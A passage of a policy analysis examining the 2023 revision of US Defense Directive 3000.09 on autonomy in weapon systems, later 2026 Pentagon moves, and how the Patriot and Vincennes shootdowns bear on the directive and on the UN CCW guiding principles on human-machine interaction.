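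The opposing camps hold similar views on what operators need to know. Bode and Watts would have international law require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. Work proposes that anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must have enough information about its performance, its doctrine, the target and the surroundings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have failed either test. But Bode and Watts require operators to use this knowledge at the moment the weapon selects a target, while Work would let a commander use it earlier and then leave the rest to the machine.

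### Too vague, or properly flexible?

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will decide it. Work, who defends the directive, agrees that it is not specific enough about how a human decision to use a weapon connects to what the weapon then does. The government still answers that one fixed level could not suit every weapon.

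That answer is partly right. No single rule would suit both a Patriot battery among friendly aircraft, which needs strict control, and a torpedo in an empty sea, which needs much less. But the answer doesn't meet the whole objection, because the department could still write down a level for each weapon. It could require every programme to record which decisions people keep in each mode and what they must know to make them.

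When a weapon goes through senior review, three named officials must be satisfied that its design allows appropriate judgment. If the weapon is exempt, as supervised air defences are, the service that wants it decides. The critics' complaint about who decides is therefore strongest for these defences, the one class of weapon in which the United States has already seen a machine fire on a target that did not exist.

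## What did the 2023 revision of the directive change?

On 25 January 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 to replace the 2012 text. The Department of Defense kept the rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the core definition of an autonomous weapon, but it rewrote much of the text around them. Some changes deal with failures from 1988 and 2003 that the 2012 text did not cover. Others ease the conditions on supervised air defences, the kind of weapon that shot down the F/A-18.

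The Pentagon attributed the revision to changes in the department, changes in the world, and rules requiring it to reissue directives within set periods, according to its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The release did not present the revision as a response to the accidents. An unnamed official quoted by Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". The changes in wording are documented, but any link between them and the shootdowns is an inference. The table shows which changes are relevant to the accidents.

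| Change in 2023 | Related failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Displays should separate the operator's actions from the system's | The order to bring Patriot launchers to ready | Extends the lesson |
| Limits on area and other conditions, as well as time | The Patriot missile that found the F/A-18 | Extends it, but might not have stopped the missile |
| Design must account for risks to non-targets | All three shootdowns | Extends it, but only for weapons under senior review |
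| Monitoring after fielding | A sky full of friendly aircraft in 2003 | Extends it |
| New senior review after substantial changes | Patriot's conversion to missile defence | Extends it, but not for exempt weapons |
| Tests of new operating states "as directed" by the testing office | Launchers on standby in automatic mode | Loosens it |
| Failures reduced to "acceptable levels" | All three shootdowns | Depends on who sets the level |
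| Wider exemption for supervised defences | Patriot in automatic mode | Loosens it |
| Waiver no longer excludes the legal review | None | Loosens it on paper |

### Who does what at the console

The 2012 directive required controls that trained operators could readily understand. The 2023 revision adds an example of how to do this, by clearly indicating which actions operators need to perform and which the system will.

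The new wording nearly describes what went wrong before the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, and the system then fired automatically. A display built to the new wording might have warned him that the system would fire as soon as a launcher became available. But the words "such as" introduce the example, so a designer could satisfy the rule in another way. The directive also defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, and it's unclear whether that includes a director at battalion headquarters who gives orders to the crews.

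The department also replaced "traceable feedback on system status" with "transparent feedback", and defined neither word. "Traceable" fits the Vincennes case better, because the crew lacked the history of the airliner's track number.

A new clause partly makes up for the loss by requiring technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But auditing can happen long after an engagement. Aegis was auditable in 1988, and analysts reconstructed the whole episode from the ship's tapes, but this could not help Captain Rogers while he was deciding. Scharre connects the clause to deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, whose workings are often hard to explain, so air-defence accidents are an unlikely source for it.

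### Limits on area, and risks to bystanders

The 2012 text required a weapon to finish its engagement within the time its operators intended, or else stop or ask them for input. The 2023 revision also requires it to stay within the intended geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space.

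An area limit is most useful for weapons that roam, such as a drone searching for tanks. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18, which was close enough to the false ballistic missile's predicted path for the interceptor's seeker to find it. Any area large enough for missile defence would have included the aircraft. The phrase about other constraints is more promising. Engineers could apply it by making an interceptor abort if its seeker finds something flying too slowly to be a ballistic missile, but the directive doesn't specifically require that.

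The revision also added a condition to the senior review that addresses the accidents more directly. Before development, the reviewing officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use together account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre calls this an important addition, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The airliner, the Tornado and the F/A-18 were all non-targets. Had the condition applied to Patriot in 2003, the Army would have had to explain how the system's classification rules would cope with thousands of friendly flights. But the condition applies only to weapons that go through senior review, and most supervised air defences do not.

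### After the weapon is in service

The 2023 revision extended the 2012 retesting rules, which applied when a system changed, to cover changes in its environment. The armed services must work with the under secretary for research and engineering and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to monitor fielded weapons and determine when a new design or a new "operational environment" calls for more tests. DOT&E must also set standards for collecting data after fielding.

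The revision closes a gap. The Army had designed Patriot's automatic mode for massed attacks, then used it in a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly. That difference alone made the old test results much less useful, even without any change to the software. Routine data collection could also have turned the anecdotes of near-fratricide from the 1991 Gulf War into evidence that somebody had to examine.

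The order to keep launchers on standby changed neither the design nor the environment, so the new monitoring duty would not necessarily have applied to it. A broader clause that also covers changes in "use" appears only among the conditions for fielding a weapon that needs senior review.

The revision also says that an approved autonomous weapon needs a second senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre thinks this addition is particularly important. Human Rights Watch suggests that it could address an old complaint that armed drones did not go through the proper approvals because they began as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

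Patriot went through the kind of change the rule is meant to cover. It was designed largely to shoot down aircraft, but from 1988 the Army gave it new software, new targets and eventually a new interceptor. A weapon approved through senior review would now need a new approval to change that much. Patriot itself would not, as long as its intended use stayed within the exemptions.

### Testing at the director's discretion

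The 2012 text required integrated tests of each new or revised operating state. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) decided only whether a changed state transition matrix required a full operational retest. Under the revised text, tests of individual states are also done "as directed by the DOT&E" and need only be "appropriate and tailored". The list of what testing must identify now includes only new operating states and "other relevant changes", and no longer mentions changes to the matrix.

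That matters for Patriot because the danger in 2003 came from a transition between familiar states. Testers who look only for new states could miss that transition unless they decide it is "relevant".

Scharre approves of the flexibility because testing methods change quickly. But its value depends on how well DOT&E uses it, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff. The cuts will probably leave fewer people to decide which changes need a trial, though a smaller office could still concentrate on the riskiest weapons.

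Other changes made the testing rules stricter. The rules now apply however a service buys a weapon, including through fast-track programmes that the Pentagon's central offices don't normally oversee. The under secretary for research must oversee both the training and certification of testers and the work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". In 2012 the department set no numerical standard and did not tell anyone to produce one. The new text still has no number and no deadline for setting one.

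### AI, and a group to give advice

Most of the new requirements on artificial intelligence come from the department's own AI policy. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system is one that people can disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways. The revised directive applies these principles to weapons and gives duties to the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, a post created in 2022.

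For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that the service has shown it can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Tornado case suggests that being able to correct a fault isn't enough if no one is obliged to do it. The Army knew of Patriot's classification fault before the war and did not correct it.

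The revision also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review and supports the officials who conduct the reviews. The directive now names the office that receives review requests and includes a flow chart of the steps they follow, which the 2012 text had left unclear.

The group's members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The under secretary for personnel and readiness, who oversees training policy, is not a member. This omission is surprising because investigators identified inadequate training as one of the main causes of the Patriot fratricides. Other members can raise the subject, and the fielding conditions include training, but it is not the main responsibility of any office in the group.

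The under secretary for acquisition must also make sure that buying rules require programmes to document any claim that a weapon is exempt, ideally once before development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as adding a box to tick so that no weapon goes unexamined. For air defences the gain is modest, because the service still makes the judgment, but it has to leave a record that others can check.

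Observers disagreed about the purpose of the procedure. Emmons (2023), in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, reported that the approval criteria had not changed, which is wrong in detail because the number of conditions rose from five to seven before development and from six to seven before fielding. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, accepted that the ethical principles had made the requirements stricter, but argued that clearer steps also gave developers a road map to approval. Both effects are plausible, but nobody outside the department can measure them because it doesn't publish its reviews. Human Rights Watch records that at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an official would not comment on whether any individual weapon had undergone a review.

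### What "minimizing" failure means

The directive's purpose is still to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. But the glossary now defines minimising as reducing both "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The directive could hardly avoid a statement of this kind. A weapon that never fires can't hit the wrong target, and the Air Force imposed roughly that policy on Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown, when it withdrew all authority to engage. The policy was acceptable because the campaign was nearly won, but a base under attack by dozens of missiles could not adopt it. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be right for weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. That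 is an argument for banning those weapons, and it leaves open how much risk to tolerate in others.

The word "acceptable" is a harder problem, because the directive doesn't specify a level of acceptable risk or say who sets it for an exempt weapon. If the research office produced its minimum thresholds, a reviewer could compare test results with them. Without them, a service that wants to field its air-defence system can decide that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable.

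The revision made a related change throughout the text. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. Klare and Human Rights Watch note that the new phrase appears six times in the 2023 version and never in the old one. Human Rights Watch objects that it implies a weapon is robust enough once the prescribed steps are complete.

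The new wording is more accurate, because no finite number of trials can ensure reliability. Its weakness is that nobody has to state how much confidence is sufficient. A service that wants to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free trials at 95 per cent confidence, but only about 1,600 at 80 per cent. A programme manager could therefore cut the trials almost in half by accepting less confidence in the same reliability figure.

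Human Rights Watch also criticised the new definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to attack, while the new one covers force "against" them. The group fears that the policy will now ignore indirect harm, for instance when a strike damages civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official said at the briefing that the change was meant to broaden the definition to anything the weapon was not designed to target.

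The texts partly support the official. The revised definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, but it no longer requires damage, so a missile that was fired at a friendly aircraft and missed would now count. This makes the definition more useful for learning from accidents, since near misses are more common than hits and reveal the same faults. The definition also now considers the intentions of commanders as well as operators. It still doesn't settle whether shooting an airliner mistaken for a fighter counts as unintended.

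The group's last complaint about wording is that the department removed the word "control" in several places. The 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation. The official said the department made the change for technical accuracy and because people had asked how control differs from judgment. The 2012 phrase has no bearing on the shootdowns, because it concerned hijacking.

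### A wider exemption

The 2012 exemption from senior review covered supervised weapons that protected crewed sites from a fixed position, or crewed vehicles from on board. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon and the people it protects can be in different places. Scharre explains that without the old condition, there may be no one beside the weapon with physical control over it who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

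Another new exempt category covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the department could now put a system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. He also notes that this category does not require the weapon to be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it would exempt a supervised weapon that guards an uncrewed boat and fires automatically at a single slow aircraft.

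The accidents offer evidence both for and against supervising weapons from a distance. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that having people on the spot doesn't guarantee safety, while the battery that shot down the Tornado had only a radio, which shows how unreliable links can be in the field. A remote supervisor who loses the link can't stop an engagement, yet the definition of a supervised weapon still requires that operators be able to end one before the damage becomes unacceptable. A careful reviewer would ask how they could do that without a connection, and for exempt weapons the service itself has to ask.

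The department also dropped the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose its own targets if communications fail. This may matter less than it appears, because the semi-autonomous exemption now covers only weapons with no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. A drone designed to pick targets after losing its link would therefore need senior review unless another exemption applied. Still, the restriction now depends on how the weapon is classified rather than on an outright design rule.

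Scharre reads the same passage on modes to mean that a weapon with an autonomous mode, such as Aegis or Patriot, must go through review. Under the flow chart, however, such a weapon can still be exempt as a supervised defence. Patriot now qualifies more easily, because the new wording covers networked defence of "platforms with onboard personnel". That could well include an advancing column of crewed vehicles, which the 2012 text left in doubt. If so, the revision moved the circumstances of the F/A-18 shootdown closer to the exempt category. Human Rights Watch concedes that an exemption for defences against objects may be legitimate.

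### The waiver

Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Scharre points to a small change in who may request a waiver. The 2012 text listed the two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, while the 2023 text lists the officials with "or", so in theory any one of them can make the request alone.

Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned that the revision also deleted the waiver clause's exception for legal reviews. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allowed a waiver "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 text allows a waiver of "the requirements in this section", which include the legal reviews that must precede development and fielding.

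The revised directive requires the services to carry out legal reviews of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, and the deputy secretary's power to grant waivers doesn't cover that requirement. A waiver can remove the separate requirement that the senior officials verify the review. The public record doesn't show whether the deletion was deliberate or a drafter thought the exception redundant.

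### An update ordered in June 2026

According to Human Rights Watch, Pentagon rules allow a directive to stand for up to ten years, so the 2023 text could have remained in force until 2033. Two events in 2026 shortened that period, at least formally.

In April the Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine, the armed forces' official procedure for deciding what to attack. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg saw it. According to the report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier automation cautions that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use.

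Those warnings resemble the findings of the Patriot investigations, though nothing in the report links them. The doctrine prefers that AI initiate actions while people monitor them, the kind of supervision that Hawley found harder than manual control. This makes interfaces and training more important, and doctrine alone can provide neither. Bloomberg also reported that the document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them.

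President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was to account for rapid advances in AI and ensure the deliberate adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the subject, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

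The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and coverage of the Pentagon's autonomy programmes from October to early December reported new memos and a planned new command but no new directive. It is unclear whether the department has issued one. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and its rules on testing, interfaces and judgment still apply unless an unreported update has replaced them.

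An article in Just Security called on the department to tighten its definitions rather than start again. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. According to the article, it is unclear how narrow the group must be, although the 2023 glossary rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Scharre considers the glossary's definition of the term the most significant clarification in the revision.

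The commentary gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it's unclear whether the original decision to attack allows the drones to hunt them one by one. The F/A-18 shootdown raised a similar problem, since the missile hit something other than the object it was launched against. Yearly reviews would let the department deal with such cases sooner than a ten-year cycle would, but they would also give each administration a regular chance to weaken the rules.

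### Speed, and who runs the tests

Most of the department's other activity in late 2026 concerned speed. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to get defences against drones into use faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must accept one another's test results, and may use a system under interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use.

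A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires completed legal reviews to go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the drone defence task force's legal adviser. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must also record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

That rule is sound because approval offices tend to notice the harm from a bad weapon more than the harm from a missing one, and drones have been flying over American bases. But the memo's shortcuts depend on what counts as a "material change". Patriot was the same system in Iraq as on the test range, doing the same nominal job, but the air traffic overhead was different. The memo is compatible with the 2023 monitoring rule if an approving officer treats a crowded sky as a new use, but an officer who considers only the unchanged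 radar and software could skip the review that matters most.

On 30 September, Hegseth also announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Its planning team is called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with target dates of 7 January for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability.

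Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* instead states that the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. Under the November memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

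Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a robotics command with a separate budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing. According to the National Law Review, the provision would establish the command in law but leave the directive's rule on human judgment as a policy that the department can rewrite. The provision was only a Senate proposal and was not certain to reach the final act.

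The career fields and the testing authority are the changes most relevant to the lessons of 1988 and 2003. A permanent career in operating autonomous systems could produce the experienced supervisors that Patriot lacked. The testing authority could undermine those lessons, because the organisation that wants the weapons would also run their trials. The National Law Review predicts that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment together, which would put testers closer to real crews but also under commanders with a stake in the result.

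In a letter of 19 October, Project Agincourt's leaders promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which the Pentagon cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They insisted that nobody would declare a system ready on paper, but gave no date for operational tests to begin. Hawley might welcome the demand that commanders show they can use the weapons. But combat performance is a poor measure of safety. Patriot would have won almost any competition on its 2003 record against ballistic missiles, yet it killed three friendly airmen in the same weeks.

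## How did human-machine interaction enter the UN guiding principles?

Governments debated autonomous weapons in Geneva partly through public working papers, so ideas are easier to trace there than inside the Pentagon. In August 2018 the United States submitted a paper that cited Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft as a reason for the directive's training rules. This is the most direct official link so far between the accidents and the directive. A link between the directive and the UN principles is harder to establish.

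### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiaries, and its parties could add one on autonomous weapons. But a single objecting state can block a decision in the CCW, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. Every phrase in the 2019 principles therefore had to be acceptable both to governments that wanted a ban and to the military powers that opposed one.

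The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and France chaired a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014. According to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the main theme was the need to keep meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. Two more expert meetings followed. Paul Scharre, by then at a think tank, spoke at the 2015 meeting and described the central question as how much autonomy weapons should have (*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015).

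At the 2016 meeting, the US delegate Michael Meier set out positions that reappear throughout the later talks. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), he told delegates that existing defensive systems "such as Patriot/AEGIS" were not lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), because the mandate covered only "emerging technologies". This placed the two systems behind the accidents outside the talks. Delegates could still learn from those systems, but the exclusion gave them little reason to examine them.

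Meier also objected to "meaningful human control" as a subjective phrase. He argued that the relationship between people and machines covers a weapon's development and use, not just the moment of engagement. He therefore preferred the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". He also proposed a non-binding document on how states should review new weapons. In his statement, he referred to "human-machine interaction" as a topic already on the week's agenda.

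Later that year the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. It works under the same consensus rule.

### The eleven principles

The Group agreed ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018. It added only one in 2019, paragraph (c) on human-machine interaction, as the advocacy group Article 36 (2019) pointed out. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November, and the text is in the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). They affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no state gave up its position by accepting them.

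Four of the principles bear on the lessons of 1988 and 2003:

- **Human responsibility (b).** People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- **Human-machine interaction (c).** This interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle". It should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on factors that include the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.
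- **Weapons review (e).** A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- **Risk assessment (g).** States should assess and reduce the risks of new weapon technology while they design, develop, test and deploy it.

Principle (c) is the one that covers operators, but it is very general. It does not mention displays, training, modes or the time an operator needs. A state could satisfy it with a well-designed console or with a commander's careful choice of when to switch a weapon on.

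Principle (c) also differs from the directive in purpose. It aims at compliance with international law, in particular the law of armed conflict, while the directive aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements. An accident can be disastrous without breaking the law of armed conflict, which mostly concerns civilians, prisoners and the wounded and barely covers a missile that kills a friendly pilot by mistake. A system could therefore repeat the F/A-18 shootdown and still comply with principle (c). This is an inference from the text, but it is consistent with a later US proposal for the Group to recognise that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation.

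### Who brought Patriot to Geneva

American sources brought the Patriot accidents into the Group's record in 2018. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), a study by an American research organisation working under a federal contract, examined the claim that having a person make the final decision to fire would protect civilians. It is among the documents of the Group's 2018 sessions.

CNA's first argument was that people often misjudge targets. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003. In one of CNA's cases, soldiers in Kunar province in 2011 mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one girl and wounding four.

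CNA then used the F/A-18 shootdown as an example of friendly fire. By its account, an early-warning aircraft had tracked two Navy jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot battalion near Karbala also tracked them, but labeled them unknown and did not match its tracks to the friendly ones. Patriot then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it defended. The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track, and the system fired within seconds.

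This differs from Hawley's account, in which the track was a phantom, and the difference affects the lesson. If the computer had mislabelled a real aircraft, someone comparing the two tracks might have caught the mistake. The friendly report on the F/A-18 would have been less obviously relevant to a phantom. Neither account explains the other's version.

CNA also asked where people could have intervened. It found that commanders had chosen to place Patriot in the Karbala Gap and had not set up corridors for returning aircraft. The early-warning aircraft had not worked towards a shared picture over the available data links, and the crews' training had not stressed awareness of other air traffic. The crews also had not told higher headquarters, which may have known more, that they were about to engage. A discussion limited to the final decision to fire would have left out all of these factors.

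CNA's broader case for judging outcomes drew on Afghanistan. From 2009 the international force there moved some decisions to the planning stage. It studied normal civilian movement before operations and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission. CNA also cited a study of early self-driving cars, which had crashed five times as often as conventional ones but had never been at fault. It concluded that following the rules was necessary but not enough. It urged the CCW to focus on reducing mistaken attacks and to compare how often they occur with autonomous and other weapons.

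I find CNA's diagnosis of the Patriot case more persuasive than its recommendation. A comparison of error rates needs many engagements, and Patriot had only eleven in 2003. A new weapon has no combat record when it is up for approval, so reviewers must also judge its controls, training and tests. The Afghan evidence supports this, because the force got better outcomes by changing its procedures. The F/A-18 shootdown is also an awkward example of human fallibility, since the machine selected the target and launched the missile. CNA acknowledged this, noting "challenges with human-machine teaming".

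Delegates may have heard a simpler version of the case from Larry Lewis of CNA, who presented it at a side event on 10 April 2018. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) reports that he described a system that asks the operator to approve a launch, and an operator who wrongly classed an aircraft as hostile and attacked it. This description fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one and contradicts CNA's written account, though the error may be the reporter's. Either way, the published summary describes an automatic launch as a human decision, which suits an argument about human fallibility.

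The next day Scharre was the guest speaker at a briefing for delegates on human-machine interaction, according to the programme, Stop Killer Robots' *Human Interaction and Control of Weapons Systems* (2018). *Army of None* came out the same year. The drafter's views could have reached delegates this way, but the programme was printed in advance, so it can't show what he told them.

### What the United States wrote about Patriot

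The American paper that August was *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which called "appropriate" a flexible term. It says the Pentagon issued the directive after a working group considered the department's past practice with autonomy, "including lessons learned". It also says a "key insight from past studies of accidents", such as those of Patriot's friendly shootdowns, is that operator error often causes failures that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent. The paper's next paragraph begins "Therefore" and sets out the directive's training requirements.

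This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between the directive's rules and the accidents, because in 2018 the US government itself gave the Patriot studies as a reason for the training rules. It is still an inference that the studies influenced the drafters in 2012. The sentence about the working group doesn't name the accidents, and the one about Patriot explains why training matters without describing what the group discussed. Officials writing six years later could have chosen Patriot as a familiar illustration.

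The United States also drew a narrow lesson. Its paper stresses operator error, training and adherence to procedures, but leaves out the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control. If Hawley is right that the crews acted as they were trained, closer adherence to procedures would not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown.

A few paragraphs earlier, the same paper names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems for which "less human involvement might be more appropriate", because a machine can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner. That is true of real missiles, but Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after its computer wrongly reported an incoming missile. The paper uses Patriot to argue for both automation and training, without explaining how the two fit together.

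The United States explained that accidental attacks that killed civilians or friendly forces would count as unintended engagements, which helps with a question the directive's glossary left open. This supports counting the shootdowns of the airliner and the Tornado as unintended, even though the crews meant to destroy the targets on their screens.

The paper doesn't mention the Vincennes, and neither do Meier's 2016 statement, the principles or the 2020 American commentary. One likely reason is that the Vincennes's crew fired the missiles themselves, which made the case less useful in a debate about machines that choose targets. Another is that the United States didn't much want to raise the deaths of 290 civilians in a forum Iran could attend. Both explanations are guesses. The fullest study of the airliner shootdown alongside the Patriot cases, by Bode and Watts, appeared only in 2021.

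### The Red Cross reached a similar diagnosis

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to agree on the type and degree of human control that weapons need. Its working paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), draws on a June 2018 round table with independent experts and on experience with civilian machines such as industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars, but cites no military accident.

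The ICRC said that an operator supervising an autonomous system needs to know what is going on, have enough time to step in, and have a means of doing so, such as a communications link. But it warned that supervision is "not a panacea", because people over-trust machines, lose track of the situation and feel less responsible when a machine stands between them and the act. Hawley found the first two problems in Patriot crews.

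The ICRC also distinguished reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well people can anticipate what it will do in a particular situation). Patriot, for example, performed well against real missiles in 2003, but its crews couldn't predict what it would do with a false track or a friendly jet.

This overlap weakens the case that the accidents were necessary to the UN debate, since the ICRC reached the same concerns from civilian engineering. The overlap doesn't show that the paper produced principle (c), because the paper is dated 20 August 2019, the first day of the Group's two-day final session that year. But the ICRC had held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2016, so delegates had had time to absorb its views. In November, ICRC (2019) welcomed the new principle.

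In April 2018, Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered delegates his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which used research on how people supervise machinery to set out levels of control over weapons. Four months later, the United States drew on the same field in its own paper to argue against focusing on control.

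### Control across a weapon's life

Several parties promoted the idea that people are involved throughout a weapon's life. In April 2018 the Group's chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, circulated a chart that delegates came to call the "sunrise" diagram. It divided the interaction between people and weapons into four phases: research and development; testing and review; deployment, command and control; and use and abort.

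Britain took up the idea in August 2018 in a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which covered human control over both weapon development and targeting. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded that the paper added a phase for national policy. The group's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists papers on human-machine interaction that France and the United States submitted to the same session.

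The British paper was about human control, a term that Washington rejected. Both governments nevertheless argued that people shape a weapon's behaviour well before anyone fires it, so the life-cycle approach had support on both sides of that disagreement.

Critics feared that governments would use control at earlier stages to make up for weak control at the moment of attack. In *Letter to the UK government*, Article 36 worried that Britain's later account of human control might concentrate too much on research and development. The Patriot shootdowns support both sides. The Army knew from tests about the fault behind the Tornado shootdown, so better decisions before fielding could have prevented it. But the designers had set the rules for automatic mode years before the war, and that early control did not help a crew facing a wrong classification.

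The United Kingdom still held its position in 2023. It told the Group that it builds accountability into each stage, from the first concept to the decision to deploy, and that people must be able to exercise judgment over a system's outcomes.

### Was the phrase a compromise?

Many states wanted "human control" and the United States wanted "human judgment", so the Group may have chosen "human-machine interaction" for principle (c) because neither side objected to it. That would explain the principle without reference to the accidents.

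In its August 2018 paper, the United States called the focus on human control "misplaced". It argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon while "only reflexively pressing a button", and so exercise hardly any judgment, whereas automation could free an operator to think about the wider situation. It also cited an Air Force system that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and then hands it back. By contrast, at least three-quarters of states treated human control as central, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Because consensus was required, neither group could impose its term.

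The wording of principle (c) fits this explanation, since it uses neither "judgment" nor "control". Among the eleven principles, "control" appears only in (d), as part of the ordinary military phrase "command and control". Principle (c) also refers to the "quality and extent" of interaction without setting a minimum, so it leaves the main dispute open.

The negotiators were already using the phrase "human-machine interaction" before 2019. It was a topic at the 2016 meeting and part of the Group's agenda in August 2018, which referred to interaction in the "development, deployment and use" of the technology, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019) linked the added principle to the matching item on the 2019 agenda. Most likely, the chairs used a neutral engineering term as a heading, states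 discussed their disagreements under it, and the Group then turned the heading into a principle.

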